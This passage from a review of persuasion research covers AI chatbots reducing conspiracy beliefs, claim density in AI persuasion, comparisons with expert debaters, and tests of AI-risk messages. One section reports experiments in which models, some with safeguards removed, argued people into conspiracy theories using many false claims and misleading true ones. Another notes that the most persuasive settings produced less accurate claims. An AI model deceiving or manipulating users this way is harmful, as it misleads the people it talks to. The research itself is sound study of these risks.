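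That would be a serious problem in a forum where attacks are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 discussions turned hostile and the error rates stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 38 of them and wrongly flag about 325 others, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

Many false alarms occur because a tense moment passes without leading to an attack. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read ChangeMyView discussions one comment at a time and decided whether to warn that an attack was coming. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for a leading model. They were about as accurate as the model overall, but they were more reluctant to raise an alarm and missed 44% of the attacks.

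When the model raised an alarm, its estimate of the danger fell after the next comment 61% of the time. For alarms raised by the volunteers, the figure was 24%, which suggests that people can often sense when an argument is about to cool down. Nine volunteers are too few to show how well people do this in general. But a sharp question about AI risk is weak evidence that an insult will follow, and a person who treats it as the start of a fight may give up on a conversation that would have recovered.

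### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

In arguments about AI risk, critics call people who expect catastrophe "doomers", while an "accelerationist" is someone who wants AI to advance faster. Either label can be an insult, but some people use them about themselves, so counting how often they appear would be a poor measure of hostility. People also differ in what they find offensive. Vargiu and colleagues cite research in which women and more agreeable people rated the same statements as more uncivil than others did.

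None of the experiments described here tested whether such labels change beliefs about AI risk. The nanotechnology experiment comes closest, and if its result applies to AI, a thread full of insults would make worried readers more worried and relaxed readers more relaxed. But its participants were reading about an obscure product with no well-known supporters or opponents. Readers who already identify with one side of the AI debate may react differently, either because they take the insults personally or because they have heard them too often to care.

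Unlike swearing, labels also group together people with very different views. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% is much closer to the median AI researcher's 5% than to someone who puts it at 95%, but an opponent may call both of them doomers. A reader who has learned to ignore doomers may then dismiss the first person without hearing that person's estimate.

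## What makes AI systems persuasive, and are they accurate when they persuade?

In experiments with AI systems, factual claims seem to account for most of the persuasion, and listeners are bad at telling which claims are true. Researchers can test what persuades people by telling a system to drop the stories, the facts or the friendly tone, keeping its other instructions the same, and repeating the conversation with thousands of people. This is harder with human canvassers, because one who stops telling stories probably changes in other ways too, perhaps by sounding less warm or asking fewer questions.

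### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that belief in conspiracy theories satisfies a need for certainty or control, and that facts therefore rarely change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the usual rebuttals fail because they are too general. For example, someone who doubts the moon landing because of the shadows in one photograph learns little from a rebuttal that doesn't address them.

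American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each theory into a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Its instructions included the participant's reasons, so it could answer them directly. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats.

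Across two experiments with 2,190 believers, the persuasive effect was 16.8 points in the first and 12.3 in the second. The often-quoted 20% is the fall as a share of initial belief, so a typical participant who started at 80 would have ended at about 64. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated group dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

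The effect showed no detectable fading at follow-ups ten days and two months later. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

*Science*, which published the study, has since issued a warning about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset and that the analysis didn't screen participants exactly as the article described. The researchers report that a corrected analysis gives effects of about the same size, and the journal is evaluating that analysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. Some of the figures may change, but the effect seems reliable.

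### Removing the facts, the tone or the AI label

An AI that patiently answers someone's reasons could persuade them through its answers or its patience. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when participants knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, when the researchers asked them to debate it, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its explanations short. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. In that version, the AI could presumably still express sympathy, ask questions and appeal to people's values, but none of this had a detectable effect by itself.

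Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. They separately varied whether the model used a human-like conversational tone. Confidence in the disputed belief fell in every version, with no significant differences between versions. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI.

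Distrust of an AI system can still make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to think a model was politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive (d = −0.31) and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

The method also works on new conspiracy theories, though apparently less well. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced these beliefs by d = 0.38, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the two original experiments. The effect was smaller probably for two reasons.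 The AI had fewer established facts to use so soon after the event, and part of the comparison group had read a fact sheet, which may have persuaded a few of them.

### Conversation, strategy and training

Most conspiracy theories are false, so a well-informed opponent has plenty of evidence against them. Someone arguing about a political question seldom has this advantage. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on 707 British political issues, using 19 language models and 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

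The researchers varied how the model communicated, how its developers or the researchers had trained it, and what it knew about the participant. Most models had a persuasive effect of around 8 to 10 points, and the table shows how much each change added to that effect.

| Change | Extra persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
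| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 points |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. For the figures in the table, the researchers used a reward model, a second AI trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this help, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Another method, which trained models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, had no significant effect.

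Post-training by the developers made a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. That is more than the researchers expect from giving a leading model a hundred times the computing power.

Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, even though some versions gave the model a participant's age, politics and written reasons for their opinion. A model can learn a lot of this during an ordinary conversation, because people who disagree with it usually explain why.

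In the most direct test of rhetoric, the researchers randomly assigned eight instructions. The instruction to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to use deep canvassing, or to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Human canvassers have succeeded mainly by telling true stories, and an AI has no life experiences to recount. Canvassers have also mostly tried to reduce prejudice, which is a different outcome from the one measured here.

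Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.77, but with so few strategies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. The rest of the study provides better evidence, since training methods that raised persuasiveness usually raised the number of claims too. Across all the conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

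A smaller American study reached a different conclusion about the value of conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom, in two experiments with 3,681 participants in total. Some participants read a single general message, some read a message tailored to their background, some had a six-turn argument with the model, and others had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted that the effects would increase in that order.

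The first three approaches worked about equally well, mostly moving opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing was usually the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration. It contained no new information or arguments, so its weak results are consistent with evidence elsewhere that facts persuade. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so a conversational advantage as large as the one in Britain should have shown up.

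The two studies' results may be compatible, because the British conversations could include more content than a 200-word message. In the American study, the messages and conversations contained much the same core arguments, and the conversations lasted a few minutes at most. If conversation persuades by delivering more information, it should have little advantage over a message that contains the same information.

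*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) supports this explanation. Walter gave the same arguments about immigration to an AI chatbot and to people who could earn a dollar by persuading a partner. Other participants read the arguments as plain text. All three formats moved opinions toward the middle of the scale by roughly similar amounts. People enjoyed the AI conversations most and thought the AI dealt best with their concerns, but neither reaction predicted a change of opinion once Walter accounted for learning and trust. Each format had fewer than 300 listeners or readers, so he could have missed a modest difference.

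### Against debaters and canvassers

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which AI systems were about as persuasive as humans on average. But many of the humans in such studies were survey participants with no particular skill at persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited stronger human opponents for the AI. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three concerned ten British policy questions, and participants chatted by text without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were told to rely on information.

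| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | The AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 online workers who had done well in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The best tournament workers, canvassers and debaters could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Even so, the highest estimated effect for any individual human was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9.

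The human persuaders could use stories, questions and listening, and in 71% of their conversations they said they relied on these methods more than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI still outperformed them by 6 points.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

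In the same experiment, an unrestricted AI answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. For some of the AI persuaders, researchers cut the messages to roughly the debaters' length and delayed each one by about a minute and a half. With these restrictions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), although its conversations contained about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's.

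### How much do the claims explain?

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned were both 11.8 points lower for the restricted AI. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship also held among the human groups alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

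This is strong evidence that claims matter, but the restriction changed several things at once. Participants had less to read and more time to think of objections while they waited. They also rated the restricted AI as more human-like, which may have affected how they responded to it.

Humans also seem to get more persuasion out of each claim. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, so they must have made only about five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Among the AI persuaders, going from 12 claims to 37 had added about 4 points, and if the same pattern held at lower numbers, going from 5 to 12 should have added about 3. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or used them better. A debater therefore can't be sure of gaining as much from an extra claim as an AI does.

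Confident wording explains less of AI's persuasive advantage. An earlier study found that a model's heavy use of maximizers, words such as "completely" that take a claim to the extreme, helped explain its advantage over humans. But in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than humans, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce its lead. The AI systems there were more persuasive while using a fairly plain style, which fits the weak and mixed results of experiments on hedging.

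The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In that experiment, the AI's instructions called for concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that conversations full of general facts about an issue were less effective at getting people to take political action. The most useful fact for someone raising money to reduce AI risk may therefore be what the money would pay for, though gifts of a few pence are weak evidence about larger ones.

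### How long do the effects last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither kind of persuader still had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

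| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK policy | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better over two months than the effect on policy views did over one, so time alone can't explain these differences. People may have little cause to return to a conspiracy theory once they have heard a good answer to their main reason for believing it. Opinions about taxes or immigration depend on values as well as facts, and people keep hearing about these topics in the news. Arguments about AI risk have something in common with both, since they include factual disputes about how AI systems behave and receive steady news coverage.

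Lasting effects are evidence against demand effects, since few people would remember months later what a researcher had seemed to want. But this applies only to the part of an effect that lasts. The 11 points that disappeared may have been real changes of mind that faded, or some may never have been real. Walter used a stricter check in an earlier experiment on American support for Ukraine. A month after an AI had argued for moderate positions, he surveyed participants from a differently named account, with a new design and unrelated questions, and still found a significant effect. However, he had compared that AI with a chatbot instructed to reinforce people's opinions, so the gap between the two groups probably overstates the persuasive AI's effect.

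It is also unclear whether these effects occur outside experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in ordinary life, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and he finds no evidence of that. Participants in the policy experiments were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most voters would spend talking to a campaign's chatbot without being paid.

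### Do more persuasive systems tell more falsehoods?

In the original conspiracy experiments, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In the 2025 policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI that could search the web, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of human professionals. It rated only 81% of the claims accurate, and the share was lower for the most persuasive models and instructions.

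When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. Using a reward model to choose replies made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average system in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

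These results don't show that falsehoods made the models persuasive. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of those it can state reliably and add others it is more likely to get wrong. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they just told it to use information. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, however, more inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

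False claims may not help a persuader, but they don't seem to hurt much either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people suspected that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Few people can check a list of statistics during a chat, and these participants had little reason to try.

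### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI should be roughly as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The AI was allowed to lie unless otherwise noted in the table.

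| AI persuader | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
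| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

These are changes from before to after the conversation, with no control group. The researchers left one out because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed something else.

On average, the standard and unsafeguarded models raised belief about as much as they lowered it. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

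A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in false belief by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against theories almost unchanged. Part of this reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI no longer argued for the theory. In these, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, its case was weaker than before.

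Accuracy didn't remove the problem completely, because a speaker can mislead with true statements, which researchers call paltering. For example, someone arguing that a government staged an attack could truthfully say that officials held an emergency exercise the same week, but leave out that they hold one every month. In the first two experiments, conversations in the most accurate quarter still raised belief by about 11 points. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately could therefore approve most of them and miss the deception.

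The comparison between models also hints that false claims aren't the source of the effect. When the models argued for theories, the share of false claims was more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini raised belief by less. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test. A fifth result, not shown in the table, came from GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of use, although the other three developers hadn't.

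Correcting misled participants also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately, from the same kind of system, and included an admission that the first conversation had been misleading. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never receive such a correction.

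People were more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote social media posts about their theory and said how likely they would be to share them. Among people who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Among those who heard the case for it, that share rose by no more than 9 points with any model. None of these increases was statistically significant, even though three of the four models had raised private belief by 16 points or more.

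### Why might more claims persuade more?

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues can't show why claim density predicts persuasion, but the researchers offer three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade the listener a little. A longer list of claims may be more likely to include the one that answers the listener's own doubt. Or the listener may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

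The second possibility has a simple mathematical form. Suppose each claim has an independent probability p of addressing a particular listener's doubt. The probability that at least one of n claims does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, then 5 claims give a 41% chance of success, 12 claims give 72% and 37 claims give 98%. The first few claims add the most, and claims beyond about 40 add almost nothing. Someone who believes that an AI could always be switched off might ignore thirty facts about how quickly AI is improving but notice one about a system that copied itself elsewhere.

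Pennycook, quoted by MIT Sloan, says that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs." The success of short answers in *Just the facts* supports this, because the AI already knew the participant's reasons and could address the relevant claim without a long list. On this view, listing many claims partly substitutes for knowing what the listener thinks. The tiny effect of personalisation doesn't necessarily contradict this, because people in a conversation reveal their doubts even to a model that starts out knowing nothing about them.

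If listeners were persuaded only because they took a long list as a sign of strength, the effect should fade quickly, since psychologists generally find that opinions formed without much thought don't last. The AI's effect faded no faster than that of the human persuaders, who made far fewer claims. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because both effects had almost disappeared by the follow-up. Listeners' inability to spot falsehoods doesn't favor either explanation, because a false claim can answer a doubt as well as a true one if the listener believes it.

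### Why do forum data point the other way?

On the forum ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to replies that change their view, replies that conceded something won more deltas, and replies labelled as using logic and evidence won slightly fewer. But the result for logic was weak, and winning replies also contained more links and examples, which suggests that they offered more information. These findings therefore conflict less with the AI experiments than they seem to.

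People may also behave differently towards an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI had no real opinion or a fixed one, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

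If so, conceding a point may help a human persuader more, because their opponent is busy preparing counterarguments. An AI that faces less resistance can go straight to the facts. The explanation may also apply to the restricted AI, since its slow, short messages made it seem more human and might have encouraged people to argue back. But Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference when they presented an AI as a human expert, perhaps because few people expect to change an expert's mind either. Tomaino's explanation also can't account for why human persuaders who made more claims were more successful.

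The two kinds of study also measure different acts. Moving a slider in a private survey carries no social risk, but awarding a delta means admitting to a named opponent and everyone else reading that you were wrong. The mock social media posts show that people can change their minds privately without being ready to say so publicly. A concession might make the public admission easier by letting the poster keep some dignity, even if it does little to change the poster's private belief.

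The AI experiments mostly compared facts with other strategies, rather than comparing facts alone with facts plus a concession. Chatbots tend to be courteous whatever their instructions, and participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the professional canvassers. An AI that makes 37 claims may therefore also be conceding points, and the experiments don't show how persuasive it would be if it made the same claims without concessions.

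## Which messages have moved the public on AI risk?

Most experiments on tone, listening and AI persuaders have used other topics, such as immigration and gun laws. Tests of messages about AI risk itself are fewer and rougher, and many come from bloggers, students and campaigners. People who read or watched a warning usually gave a somewhat higher estimate of the risk or said they were more worried, but messages about extinction have done worse at making people willing to act.

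### Early tests of essays and videos

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a 2016 experiment in which Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. More than 3,000 took part. The last digit of each reader's birth date decided which of five essays they got. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth was about whether we live in a computer simulation, and its readers were the control group.

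Concern rose by about half a point on average. The essays on AI risk did significantly better than the control. None did significantly better than the others, although they included a chatty explainer, a set of questions and answers, and an academic summary that several commenters found dry. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, a larger share than remained a month after the AI conversations about British policy. But about a third of Alexander's participants didn't return for the second survey, and those who did may have cared more about the subject.

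These readers were far from typical. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. They also tended to like the author. One commenter suspected that some had raised their answers out of politeness, and wondered whether the result would hold for "someone less beloved".

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports a 2023 test of articles and videos about the danger from AI. The Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults online. Each read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, but there was no control group. Videos raised the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than articles did, but the videos featured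 Hawking or Elon Musk, so the difference may have come from the speaker.

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. This figure may overstate how many people were persuaded. More than 90% of people don't mention AI or robots when they first answer the question, and someone who has just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI when asked to name a danger, whether or not the video was convincing.

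### Ten arguments and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public from 2024, with about 570 people in total and 500 in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

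The arguments barely raised people's estimates on average. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%, which apparently means percentage points. If 100 of the 500 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time even if the arguments were equally likely to raise or lower estimates.

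One of the eleven arguments was a control. Like the others, it appeared under a line introducing "an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but only two arguments did worse at raising estimates.

Each argument had only about 45 readers, so the music argument might rank lower if the study were repeated. But the result is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people how convincing an argument is. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

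The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates, although people who worry about AI risk use it constantly. A commenter suggested a likely reason, which is that the experts' figure reassured many participants. The argument gave 5% as an example of the substantial credence experts put on human extinction, but participants' starting estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

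The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because people gain tools that could cause a catastrophe or because events move too fast. Arguments that presented AI as a dangerous new agent, such as a second intelligent species, were less effective.

The method of answering also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their estimates much more often, in both directions. Someone who first set a slider to 15% may later set it to 13% or 18% without having changed their mind, whereas a typed number is easy to repeat exactly. These slips mostly cancel out in the average, but they inflate the number of people who seem to have changed their minds.

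Before reading any argument, people gave substantially lower estimates of AI risk when they answered by clicking buttons. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, two surveys could find different levels of public fear because one offered buttons.

### Counterarguments with and without answers

AI Impacts originally listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it still said they found the argument fairly compelling. In rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

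Forty people is a small sample, but a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That makes the evidence that estimates fell with counterarguments stronger than the evidence that they rose in the main poll. Whether the counterarguments caused the drop is less certain, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw counterarguments.

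The drop fits O'Keefe's finding that messages persuade less when they mention objections without answering them. A commenter suggested answering each objection, hoping this would cancel the harm of merely listing objections and give people a fuller understanding of the argument.

At the Harvard book talk, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then took questions from Kestin for about 35. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares found an average rise of 6 points afterwards, and the size of the rise varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

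| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

So counterarguments don't always push estimates down, although the talk had no control group to show whether Soares's answers made the difference.

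The four groups started with similar views, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers rose more. But participants reported their familiarity only after the talk. People whose views had just changed may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would produce the same pattern. The experts' fall comes from two people. In Alexander's experiment, readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all readers, and chance could explain that difference. Neither result establishes that newcomers are easier to persuade, though they may well be.

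The size of the Harvard rise is also uncertain. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each to calculate the average. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having risen by 20 points, from the midpoint of the 40–60% range to that of the 60–80% range. Soares was studying his own talk, so a repeat of the study by people with no stake in the talk would be more convincing.

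### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim with 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risk, present harms or benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

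The existential headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31. The rise on the longer scale was 3% of its range, compared with 6% on the shorter scale, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

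The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The first column comes from the first two experiments, and the second column comes from the third experiment, which repeated their questions.

| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

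Only the fall in perceived impact supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the estimate had the opposite sign when the study was repeated. People also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't make people dismiss present harms. But participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The critics' complaint is partly about how dangers compete for that space and time, which ratings can't measure. The control group also read nothing, so the other groups could more easily guess what the study was about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a reading experiment with AI experts that used an ordinary news story about AI as its baseline, which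 makes the comparison fairer.

Longer warnings may affect people's general view of AI more than their view of the specific danger. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. They compared the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. They found overwhelming evidence that participants came to see AI's effect on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and strong evidence that they lost confidence in safety testing (about 37). The result was inconclusive on whether participants changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

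To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing and control before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the drop in confidence in testing may therefore reflect the change in wording. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is more reliable, although the analysis didn't use a control group.

In the main part of the experiment, 718 other people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to the substance of a text than to its style, which would also explain why Alexander's four essays did about equally well.

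### Stories with a victim

In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in numbers. Every story increased concern, but those about a victim increased it significantly more. Readers found the victim stories more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference.

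Deep canvassers rely on true stories, and there are none yet about an existential catastrophe caused by AI. But the most compelling story in the experiment, about someone killed or injured by an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented, while the others came from news reports. Stories about invented victims can apparently raise concern too. Nerve agents have killed real people, though, and readers may find an existential catastrophe harder to imagine.

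A vivid story can also mislead by making readers very worried about something very unlikely. The experiment measured how worried people were, and a campaigner who chose messages only by their effect on concern couldn't tell whether those messages had misled people.

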